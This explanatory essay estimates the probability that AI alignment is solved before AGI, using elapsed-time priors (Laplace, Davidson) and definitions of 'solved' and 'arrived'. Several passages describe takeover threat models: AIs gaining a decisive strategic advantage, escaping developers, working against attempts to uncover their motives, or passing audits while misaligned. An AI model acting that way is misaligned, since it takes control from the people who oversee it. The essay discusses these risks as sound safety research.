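# Estimating whether AI alignment will be solved before AGI arrives

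## The question, and how elapsed time becomes a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Researchers are working on both, and as of December 2026 they have finished neither. How likely are they to finish alignment first?

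The order matters because whoever builds AGI before anyone knows how to align it must either run a system whose aims nobody can vouch for or leave it switched off. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how fast AI development should go, models the worst outcome of running it, an irreversible loss of human control. In that model, a more capable system is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape its developers, so the danger grows with capability. But a safety method learned now continues to protect the stronger systems of later years. A solution that comes before AGI should therefore do much more good than the same solution a few years after it.

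The favourable order, in which alignment is solved before AGI arrives, is easy to take for granted. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of the path from AGI to artificial superintelligence, assumes that researchers will sufficiently solve safety and alignment, to keep its scope clear. That is a fair way to limit a study, but the assumption might be false, and it would be useful to know roughly how likely it is to hold.

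It is hard to take the obvious approach of measuring how far AGI development and alignment research have each come and how fast they are moving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. For alignment, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

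A cruder starting point is how long people have been trying. A problem that has gone unsolved for decades probably won't be solved next week, but there is also little reason to think it will stay unsolved for a hundred thousand years. We can turn this reasoning into a probability distribution for when alignment will be solved and another for when AGI will arrive, and later adjust both for better evidence. A short formula then gives the chance that alignment comes first, though the answer depends on what counts as "solved" and "arrived".

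### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays at 0.12 a year, the chance that the event happens within a year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard late in the year applies only if the event has not already happened. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses this example for a catastrophe, and the arithmetic is the same for a research success. Hazards, unlike probabilities, add up over time, so ten years at this rate give a cumulative hazard of 1.2 and a probability of 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70 percent.

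If researchers knew that the hazard for solving alignment was a constant 0.12 a year, thirty years of failure would not change their estimate of the chance of success in the thirty-first. Elapsed time is informative only because nobody knows the hazard, and a long run of failures is evidence that it is low.

### Laplace's rule, in trials and in years

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic treatment of an unknown chance. Imagine somebody who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. How confident should they be about tomorrow? Laplace assumed that each day is a trial with the same unknown probability p of success, and that before any observation every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Updating on the record by Bayes' theorem gives his rule of succession. After S successes in T trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds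 is

(S + 1) / (T + 2)

It is as if the observer had seen one virtual success and one virtual failure before the real record began. Without the virtual success, an event that had never happened would always have an estimated probability of zero.

Laplace dated the start of history to 5,000 years ago, which gave him 1,826,213 sunrises, as *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts. His rule then puts the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at one in 1,826,215. The reasoning set off a long debate. Laplace conceded that the odds of a sunrise would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood the principle behind days and seasons. His rule suits people who lack that kind of understanding, or who want to set it aside temporarily to see what the record alone implies.

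A further difficulty with research is that time does not come divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, Epoch AI, 2022) illustrates the problem with an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Two seismologists apply the same rule to the same data to estimate the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial, so the chance of an earthquake in the next trial is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 1/3, and the chance of quiet is 2/3. The other treats each year as a trial and multiplies the ten yearly chances of quiet, 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, to get 11/21, or 52 percent.

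They disagree because they began from different beliefs, perhaps without noticing. Laplace's uniform prior gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success. Before seeing any data, the seismologist who counts in decades therefore assigns a 1/2 chance to a quiet decade. The one who counts in years assigns it 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, which is 1/11.

If one cuts the decade into N equal parts, the chance of another quiet decade is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), and this settles towards 1/2 as the parts get smaller. Sevilla and Erdil recommend going all the way to that limit. After T years without a success, the chance of no success in the next t years is then

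T / (T + t)

This is the time-invariant Laplace rule, and it gives the same answer whether time is measured in days or decades. Historians of AI usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 70 years without AGI as of 2026. Under the rule, the chance of another ten years without AGI would be 70/80, or 87.5 percent, and the chance of another 70 years without it would be 50 percent.

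The rule assumes that successes arrive at a constant but unknown rate, λ, and that there has been one virtual success. Sevilla and Erdil start from a prior for λ proportional to 1/λ, because only a prior of that form stays the same when the unit of time changes. But it puts so much weight on rates near zero that, for an event nobody has yet observed, it leads to the absurd forecast that the event will never happen. Adding one virtual success fixes this problem. After T years of failure, the probability density for the rate is then T e^(−Tλ), and averaging the chance of t more years of failure, e^(−tλ), over that density gives T/(T + t).

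The repair assumes that very low rates are unlikely, so the rule is too optimistic when there was good reason to expect a long effort and the effort so far has been short. After one year of work on any problem, it gives a 90 percent chance of success within the next nine years. The bias fades as the record grows long enough to outweigh the prior. Alignment research began much later than AI research, so the alignment forecast needs more care.

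### Why long-unsolved problems look likely to stay unsolved

Under the time-invariant rule, a project that has failed for T years has even odds of failing for another T. This is a form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that uncertainty about a constant hazard is enough to produce this tendency. It doesn't require things to grow sturdier with age, which is one common explanation.

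Suppose, for example, that a problem's hazard is either 0.1 or 0.01 a year, and that the two are initially equally likely. The average hazard is 0.055. Now suppose thirty years pass without a solution. The chance of that is e^(−3), about 5 percent, if the hazard is 0.1, and e^(−0.3), about 74 percent, if it is 0.01. So the odds are now roughly 15 to 1 in favour of the lower hazard, and the average has dropped to about 0.016, even though the problem is as hard as it was before.

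Ord does the same for a continuous range, with the unknown hazard equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum K. The chance of surviving to time t, averaged over these possibilities, is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt). For large t, this is approximately 1/(Kt) and the effective hazard is approximately 1/t, as in the time-invariant rule. He compares this to a radioactive isotope of unknown half-life. The longer an atom lasts, the longer one should expect it to last, although nothing in the atom is changing. Ord calls this gain in robustness evidential, not causal. Similarly, decades of research without an answer are a reason to expect a longer wait, but they do not make the answer harder to find.

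Many people think the hazard in research rises over time, since each generation builds on the last. Ord finds that the effect still holds, in a weaker form, if the hazard grows as a power of time and only its scale is unknown. For instance, if the hazard grows in proportion to time, the chance that T years of failure will be followed by another T is 1/4 instead of 1/2. If the hazard grows exponentially, the effect disappears, which may be why human lifespans do not show it.

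The effect also requires that hazards arbitrarily close to zero be possible. In the example with two values, the average can never fall below 0.01, and after about a century we would learn almost nothing from further failure. The effect weakens as we gain other knowledge. Someone who has studied mortality tables learns very little about a person's prospects just from the fact that the person has lived this long.

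The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same T/(T + t) by another argument, which Ord also examines. If the present moment is not special, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's total lifespan, so there is a 50 percent chance that at least as much time lies ahead as behind. There is a 95 percent chance that the time remaining is between 1/39 of the age and 39 times the age. For a 70-year-old research project, that range is from under two years to 2,730 years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that Gott's rule is right only for someone who can identify no time scale in the process, and that his own examples don't meet this condition. The Berlin Wall, for example, depended on political loyalties that shift over a generation of about thirty years. The same objection applies to research, because people know something about how long ambitious projects take.

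### Davidson's semi-informative prior

Tom Davidson set out to restore that knowledge in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asks what someone isolated since 1956 should believe about when AGI will arrive if they have learned only two things each year: how many researchers and how much computing power the field was using, and that AGI had not arrived.

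Applying Laplace's rule to the 64 years up to 2020 gives a 1/66 chance that AGI arrives in the next year and about a 20 percent chance that it arrives by 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success. With years as trials, it would have told the Dartmouth researchers that they had a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Very ambitious projects rarely succeed that quickly. A forecaster who starts far too optimistic and updates correctly on 64 failures is still too optimistic at the end, because the failures are the only source of doubt. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length, falling to 83 percent with two-year trials and rising to 99 percent with monthly ones.

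His alternative keeps Laplace's structure and makes four of its inputs explicit:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success one would have given the first year (or other unit) of effort, before seeing any failure.
- The number of virtual successes governs how quickly failures lower that chance. Fewer virtual successes mean faster updating.
- The start date is the point from which failures begin to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956, and also tries 2000, by when computing power comparable to a brain's had become affordable.
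- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, a 1 percent increase in all the research done so far, or a 1 percent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system.

Defining a trial as a percentage increase builds in diminishing returns. When the number of researchers grows exponentially, each year adds roughly the same number of trials, so the hazard does not rise rapidly.

The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to pin down. Davidson looks for it in four groups of comparable cases.

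| Comparable cases | What they suggest | First-trial probability (per year) | Davidson's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the failures | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
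| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | A high value would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs every decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | History holds perhaps two | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of a resolution each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

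He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and says that a reasonable estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more. He considers all four arguments fairly weak. The mathematical data are the best evidence of the four, but proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a start in 1956 and one trial per calendar year, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent. Defining trials by research effort instead raised it to 8 percent, and defining them by computing power raised it to 15 percent, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly. He then averaged over these versions, reduced the weight of those that had given a lower probability to AGI not arriving by 2020, and included an initial 10 percent probability that AGI is impossible. The result was about 8 percent by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave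 between 1 and 18 percent.

These numbers date from 2021 and are now of historical interest. Even then, they deliberately left out what AI systems could do. They also fall as time passes without AGI, so Davidson calculated that his 8 percent would drop to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The method has lasted better, and it needs so little information that one can also apply it to alignment.

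### Effective elapsed time

The method reduces to one convenient number. Davidson represents uncertainty about the chance p of success in each trial by a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. Here α is the number of virtual successes and β the number of virtual failures. The average value of p is the share of successes among all these imagined observations, so before any real trial it is

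α / (α + β)

and this is the first-trial probability, ftp for short. Each real failure adds one to the count of failures. After n of them the average is α/(α + β + n). Dividing top and bottom by α gives

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (1/ftp + n/α)

With one virtual success, α = 1, and the yearly chance of success after n years of failure is 1/(1/ftp + n), where ftp is the first-trial probability. The denominator is the effective elapsed time.

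The sum makes sense because a low initial chance and a long record of failure lower the forecast in the same way. Davidson compares two observers, each with one virtual success. One began with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and has seen ten failures, while the other began with 1/20 and has seen none. Both now give the next trial a chance of 1/20, and their forecasts will stay equal as long as they see the same results. After ten more failures, for example, both will be at 1/30. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore has the same effect as counting about 300 years of failure before the work has begun.

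Effective elapsed time, E, also replaces T in the time-invariant rule. The chance of failing in the next trial is (E − 1)/E, in the one after that E/(E + 1), and so on. When these are multiplied together, most terms cancel, leaving a chance of (E − 1)/(E + t − 1) of no success in t more years. For large E, this is approximately E/(E + t). With the 64 years to 2020 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, E is 364, and the chance of AGI in the following 16 years is 16/379, which is the 4 percent that Davidson reports.

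We can see how much the first-trial probability matters by considering AGI in 2026, after 70 years of failure. This example uses one virtual success, treats each calendar year as a trial, and ignores both the possibility that AGI is impossible and anything known about current AI systems.

| First-trial probability | Effective elapsed time | Chance in the next year | Chance within ten years | Years until even odds |
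|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 72 | 1.4% | 12% | 71 |
| 1/100 | 170 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 370 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 1,070 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1,069 |

In the row for 1/300, the seventy years people have actually spent make up less than a fifth of the effective total, so most of the pessimism comes from the judgement about how hard the problem looked at the start. Davidson reaches the same conclusion from his own figures. He argues that failure so far is a good reason to doubt very short timelines, but that someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1 percent must be relying mainly on a low first-trial probability. The starting judgement matters even more for a younger field such as alignment, because there are fewer years of failure to weigh against it.

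The choice of one virtual success is less important, within limits. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, gives the example of a first-trial probability of 1/100 followed by 100 failures. The yearly chance then falls to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten, which seems too small a drop after a century of failure. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, each year of failure counts double, so the yearly chance in the 1/300 row would be 1/440 instead of 1/370.

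All of these formulas make success certain if people keep trying long enough, so none allows for a problem that has no solution. One can assign some probability to impossibility, as Davidson does, and raise it with each failure. If the probability that AGI is impossible starts at 20 percent, the failures up to 2020 raise it to only 23 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but to 67 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/10. An increase that large is a lot to conclude from 64 years of failure, which is another reason to distrust a high first-trial probability.

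### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

A critic may object that there was no first trial at AGI. Nobody had any chance of building it in 1957, because the computers, the data and the ideas did not exist. Most inventions look like this in hindsight. No amount of effort in ancient Greece would have produced an electric light bulb, but by the late nineteenth century, after decades of work on electricity, several people were close. A model that gives every year the same chance of success seems to misrepresent how invention happens. And if the first year's chance was really zero, it is hard to see how a number assigned to that year could help forecast the 2030s.

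Davidson accepts that the model is unrealistic and offers several answers. One is to start counting later, say in 1966, once success had become at least conceivable. He admits that this is only a patch, since the true chance would have risen gradually rather than all at once. Another is to model the stages explicitly. He simulated projects that must complete a series of steps in order, holding fixed the overall chance of success in the first hundred years. The yearly chance was far lower than in the simple model in the early years, but after about fifty years the two agreed to within a factor of about two. Under the model, only one step might remain by then.

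His best answer is that the first trial need not refer to anything that happened in 1957. The inputs determine a probability distribution over the total number of years a project will take, and one can judge that distribution directly. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 25 percent chance of success within the first hundred years and even odds within about three hundred. People can debate whether those odds are reasonable for an ambitious research project without settling what a trial is.

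This seems enough to make the number meaningful, but not accurate, and the reply about stages holds only for someone who has no idea how many remain. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 knew that exactly two independent steps were missing, both attempted without success since 1956, and applied Laplace's rule to each. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 4 percent instead of 20. With three missing steps, it would be 0.8 percent. A forecaster who could see that the last step was nearly complete would have to raise the estimate just as far. Davidson advises forecasters to ignore elapsed time and extrapolate progress directly when they can measure what fraction of a project is complete and how fast that fraction is growing, as they long could with the number of transistors on a chip.

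## Deciding what counts as solved and what counts as arrived

An elapsed-time prior forecasts when a defined event will happen, and "alignment is solved" isn't yet defined well enough to be one. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. That view is compatible with the essay's title, because methods that work fairly well on today's models may not work on systems much more capable than people. Alignment has more or less been solved before AGI if "solved" means good behaviour from today's models, but it is still a long way from solved if the term means good behaviour from superhuman systems.

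"AGI" is as loosely defined as "solved", since people use it for several events that could be years apart. How we define the two terms may change the estimate as much as which priors we choose.

### How safe counts as solved

The strictest definition of "solved" is a method that reduces the risk from misaligned AI to zero. This definition is convenient in a model, because nothing can go wrong afterwards, but it may be impossible to meet. In 2022 the researcher Thomas Kwa commented on the wording of *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, which Froolow (2022) circulated to gather inputs for a model of AI risk. Kwa pointed out that solving the alignment problem does not mean being able to create a provably aligned AGI.

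One can instead call alignment solved once risk falls to an acceptable level. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) suggests a threshold of about 1 in 1,000 for the total risk from the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving alignment would take about fifty years. He describes these estimates as very uncertain.

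McAleese's straight line is a compromise between opposing effects. Researchers may make the easiest discoveries first, which would slow later progress. But there will probably be more researchers, and their experiments should become more relevant as the AI systems they study become more like the first superintelligence. The table below starts from his 50 percent risk in 2022 and compares his straight line with a curve on which the risk halves every ten years, a period chosen arbitrarily for illustration.

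| Risk that counts as solved | Year reached if risk falls one point a year | Year reached if risk halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2047 | 2032 |
| 10% | 2062 | 2045 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2072 | 2112 |
| Zero | 2072 | Never |

If AGI arrives in 2050, alignment is solved first on both curves with a threshold of 25 percent, on only one with a threshold of 10 percent, and on neither with a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

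Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, sets a much lower bar. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he would accept an AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He sets the bar there because he thinks almost all the difficulty lies in getting away from near-certain extinction, and that getting the risk below 5 percent after that would take only slightly more effort. If he is right, the risk will fall very steeply once researchers overcome the main difficulty, so most reasonable thresholds will give similar dates.

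Whatever the threshold, nobody can run the transition to superintelligence a thousand times and count the failures, so a risk estimate like 1 in 1,000 will always be partly a judgement. *Safety timelines* (Apart Research, 2022) proposes making that judgement explicit. A panel of 15 recognised experts would say how confident they are that a proposed solution would make transformative AI increase human flourishing, assuming it was released within the next five years and nobody acted maliciously. The solution would count if their average confidence exceeded some percentage, which the proposal leaves open.

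Using a panel of experts to decide when alignment is solved produces a definite date, but experts can agree and be wrong. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of astronomy. By 500 CE, scholars had settled on the view that the Sun goes around the Earth, and the consensus held until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. With superintelligence, experts might learn they were wrong from a catastrophe. So anyone who relies on a panel also needs to estimate how often it would approve a method that fails.

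A much more modest standard is a method that works only for the next model. Developers have to meet this standard again with every release, and if Hubinger is right about current models, they have mostly been meeting it. Meeting it provides little evidence about AGI until the next model is AGI.

Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* takes a position between these extremes. On his definition, people have solved the problem if they have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely get the main benefits of those agents' abilities, and have not lost control. If they never build such agents, they have avoided the problem. If they build them but can safely use them only for limited tasks or under severe restrictions, they have handled it. He does not require a solution to be permanent, to work for the most powerful AI that could ever exist, or to let careful developers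 keep pace with reckless ones. He leaves these out because safe superintelligence could help achieve them.

Carlsmith's definition suits his purpose, but it can't be used to estimate whether alignment will be solved before AGI arrives. Nobody can meet it until superintelligence exists, presumably after AGI, so the answer would be no by definition. "Any survivors" has a similar problem, because people can check it only after the danger has passed. For the estimate to be informative, "solved" has to mean that people know a method, and have good reason to trust it, before they need it.

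### From automated research to catastrophe

On the AI side, the earliest of the usual candidates is automated AI research, which cannot come later than AGI because AI research is one of the cognitive tasks that an AGI could do. The term covers more than one event. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", which arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The research organisation METR models a broader event in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

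AGI comes next, since it must also do cognitive work unrelated to building AI. Transformative AI will probably follow, because it is defined by its effects on the world and companies take time to adopt new technology. This order is less certain, because systems that fall short of AGI could transform the economy if enough people used them.

After that comes AI that could take control against human wishes. Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage and describes several forms of it. A single AI might be able to take over alone, or a group might be able to by coordinating. Many AIs might also disempower people by seeking power separately, whether quickly or slowly. All of these depend on how strong the rest of the world is, so better defences could delay them. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from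 gaining this advantage. He finds it harder to prevent a group from gaining it, because the defence against one powerful AI is likely to rely on others. We might also not notice when AI gains this ability.

The gap between AGI and this point could be short or long. Kwa expected that the first AGI would be too weak to disempower humanity unless progress was very fast, and that stronger systems would follow within days to years. In a 2014 survey that McAleese cites, the median expert gave a 75 percent chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, which leaves room for a longer gap.

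The last candidate for the AI milestone is the catastrophe itself, which may never happen. If the definition of solved alignment stays fixed, choosing a later AI milestone can raise the probability that alignment comes first but cannot lower it. This is one reason surveys with different wordings give different answers. A high probability may therefore just reflect a generous choice of milestone.

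Each AI event makes a meaningful race only with an alignment method suited to it.

| AI finish line | Alignment finish line to compare it with | What alignment coming first would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | A method for making AI researchers trustworthy | People could hand safety research to AI with some confidence |
| AGI | A method that keeps the risk from AGI and its more capable successors below a stated level | Developers would know how to build AGI safely before they could build it at all |
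| Transformative AI | The same, at a cost that ordinary users of AI would accept | Widespread use need not mean widespread risk |
| AI able to take control | A method for such systems, in use by everyone who can build one | Whether people keep control would not depend on luck |
| Catastrophe | Any measure, adopted widely enough, that would prevent it | The catastrophe would not happen |

Estimates are misleading when their definitions of "solved" and "arrived" don't match. If "arrived" means an automated coder in 2028 and "solved" means a zero-risk method for every possible AI, alignment would almost certainly not be solved first, but an automated coder might be quite safe without such a method. At the other extreme, if "solved" means a method that works for the next model, alignment could be solved in time for each earlier model and still not be solved for the one that matters.

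The AGI row is a reasonable default, with McAleese's 1 in 1,000 as one possible level. The alignment forecast must then assume that AGI has not yet arrived. Kwa made this point about a reliable test for misalignment. He expected people to have one within days of deploying an aligned superintelligence, so he wanted the survey to ask when they would have one if nobody had developed AGI. Counting solutions that a future AGI might supply would likewise make the alignment forecast earlier, even though those solutions would come after AGI.

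### Being ahead at the line is not enough

The alignment researcher Leo Gao describes the problem as a race between AI and alignment. AI finishes when there is an AGI capable of causing an existential catastrophe, and alignment finishes when researchers are able to align that AGI. In his model, if AI finishes first, the result is automatic failure. If alignment finishes first, people survive that moment, but they can still fail later if alignment does not keep improving in proportion to AI's abilities. Gao thought it plausible that researchers were not on track even to finish alignment first, although he was not very confident in the model.

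Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40 percent chance that alignment is ahead when AGI arrives and, if it is, a 70 percent chance that it keeps up afterwards. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent. In Gao's model, the chance that alignment comes first is always an upper limit on the chance of a good outcome.

That holds only under his definitions of "solved" and "arrived." If "arrived" refers to AGI as usually defined, and Kwa is right that the first AGI will be too weak to take over, alignment could be solved after AGI arrives and still be in time. The probability that alignment is solved first could then be higher or lower than the probability of a good outcome.

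### Is alignment an event at all?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that "solving the alignment problem" is a clear way to describe the goal. He compares it to asking whether engineers will solve the "rocket alignment problem" before they launch the first rocket to the Moon. Reaching the Moon is what matters, and the rocket can do that without anyone declaring a problem solved. Shlegeris is also unsure that the first AGI is the right thing to ask about, and suggests it might be better to ask what share of the resources under AI systems' control ends up serving human purposes.

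He is right that we care about the outcome. But someone deciding whether to launch still has to estimate the chance that the rocket arrives, and that depends on what the engineers know by launch. We can use "solved" to mean that they know enough to make success very likely. The objection does show that there is no natural threshold for "enough", so a forecaster has to choose one and state it.

The level of alignment that counts as solved may also rise over time. Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes of their new uses. He expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, not one clever idea. A yes-or-no forecast estimates when developers' ability to align AI will first reach a fixed level. Safety requires that ability to meet the level needed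 for as long as people use powerful AI, and the level needed depends on what AI can do and what people use it for. Both are rising, so alignment could keep improving and still be good enough in 2028 but not in 2031.

### Correcting each model in turn

If AI progress comes in many small steps, developers may never need to solve alignment in advance. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, makes this case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In 2023 he co-led a team at OpenAI that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years, a plan he discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team planned first to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, which would then help with the rest. He now argues that people don't have to align superintelligence directly if they have a model that is as good as they are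 at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. Because the work is in their own field, human researchers should be able to read and understand what the model does. Leike expects this model to emerge from a series of small improvements, so developers can adapt their safeguards to each new version.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes how this could work for early AGI. Developers audit a model several times during training, for example by examining its internal representations and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind training as far as necessary, change something and try again. Once the warning signs stop, they release the model and keep monitoring it. The hope is that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they don't understand it well enough to prevent it.

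Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that he expects developers to survive their mistakes because he does not think a new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His reasons are that new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far followed a very smooth trend.

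One known weakness of the method is that repeated testing selects for models that pass the tests, whether or not they are aligned. Anthropic thinks developers with a full set of excellent tests could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three tests, a handful of repetitions could let a misaligned model through. Anthropic also expects the approach to become less reliable once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning.

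Yudkowsky objects that some failures allow no second attempt. One of his examples in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed to accept software updates from Earth so that engineers could correct problems on Mars. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers could no longer send corrections, and they lost the lander. He also cites the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost shortly before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted, and no test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

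Yudkowsky grants that people can learn from weaker AI systems, but he questions whether they can learn enough when they can experiment safely only on systems that could not take over if they tried. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion, since the borrower can work out when stealing would be worthwhile.

Carlsmith replies that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, which worked because engineers had learned what they needed in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough. He accepts that this might fail with AI, for instance if AI systems work against attempts to discover their motives. Both sides agree that a first critical attempt is possible and that experiments before it are useful, but they disagree about how much of what developers learn from systems they can check will carry over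 to systems they can't. Yudkowsky's examples show that a design for correcting errors can itself fail, but they don't show how often this would happen with AI. Past successful corrections don't settle the matter either. Transformer quotes Leike as saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman.

The dispute also affects what a forecaster should count as a trial. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* suggests that humanity could probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong answer even after three hundred years if it could not observe much smarter AI and try again. If that is right, the number of chances to fail safely would be a better measure of progress towards alignment than calendar years.

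### When a yes-or-no race is good enough

A race between two dates is a good approximation if Yudkowsky is right that one failure could be final, because people would then need a working method by a specific moment. If Leike's approach continues to work, it makes more sense to estimate how likely each new model is to cause irreversible harm and add up those risks over time.

Treating alignment as either solved or unsolved also works better when the risk falls quickly. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in a thirty-year span, and that during five of those years research reduces the risk from 50 percent to 1 in 1,000. The chance that AGI arrives in those five years is 5/30, or about 17 percent. If it arrives outside those years, alignment is clearly solved or clearly unsolved, and a yes-or-no answer loses little. But if the risk falls by one percentage point a year from 50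 percent in 2022, "unsolved" describes both a 45 percent risk in 2027 and a 15 percent risk in 2057. In that case we should estimate the risk at the date AGI arrives, which requires a model of partial alignment.

### A checklist for the two finish lines

Before calculating or comparing alignment-first probabilities, it is worth settling four things:

- **Event.** Say which AI systems the alignment method must work for and what level of risk is acceptable. On the AI side, say what a system must be able to do, or what effect it must have. The count of past years without success should start from when people began to work towards that same event.
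- **Judge.** Decide who determines that each event has happened. Employers' choices could settle the date of an automated coder, but alignment will probably need an expert panel, along with an estimate of how often it would be wrong.
- **Date.** Researchers may discover an alignment method years before others accept it, and a company may have AGI for months before it tells anyone. If the AGI date is when a company first has the system, an alignment method that the company learns of only after that is too late.
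- **Adoption.** Decide whether a solution counts before developers use it. Kwa warned that people might distrust a test for misalignment and deploy a misaligned AGI anyway. Carlsmith adds that whoever solves the problem may have too little power compared with less careful developers, or may solve it when a rogue AI is already loose. One can require adoption, which makes the alignment date later, or date the discovery and multiply by a separate estimate of the chance that developers adopt it in time.

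## Calculating the answer when the two dates are independent

Once we have defined AGI and what counts as solving alignment, the simplest way to calculate the probability that alignment is solved first is to assume that the two dates are independent. Under this assumption, learning when AGI will arrive would not change our estimate of when researchers will solve alignment. This is unrealistic, because the two projects share many people, companies and computers, but it shows what the elapsed-time priors imply on their own. The calculations below count alignment as solved once there is a method that keeps the risk from AGI and its more capable successors below a stated level.

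### If we knew both hazards

Suppose alignment has a constant hazard of h_S a year and AGI has a constant hazard of h_A. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(h_S + h_A)t). Multiplying this by alignment's hazard and adding up over all future moments gives the chance that alignment comes first:

P = ∫₀^∞ h_S · e^(−(h_S + h_A)t) dt

P = h_S / (h_S + h_A)

If alignment's hazard is 3 percent a year and AGI's is 10 percent, P, the probability that alignment is solved first, is 3/13, or about 23 percent. Alignment has this chance even though its average waiting time is 33 years and AGI's is ten, because waiting times with a constant hazard vary a lot around their average. Halving both hazards would double the average waiting times but leave P unchanged.

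The formula comes from the economics of patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled firms whose completion dates are random and who can raise their hazard by spending more. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total hazard. In his model firms commit all their money at the start, whereas in Lee and Wilde (1980), *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, they spend continuously until one succeeds. This changes how much a firm wants to spend, but not its chance of winning at given hazards. The firms in these models all pursue the same invention, but the arithmetic works equally well for two different inventions.

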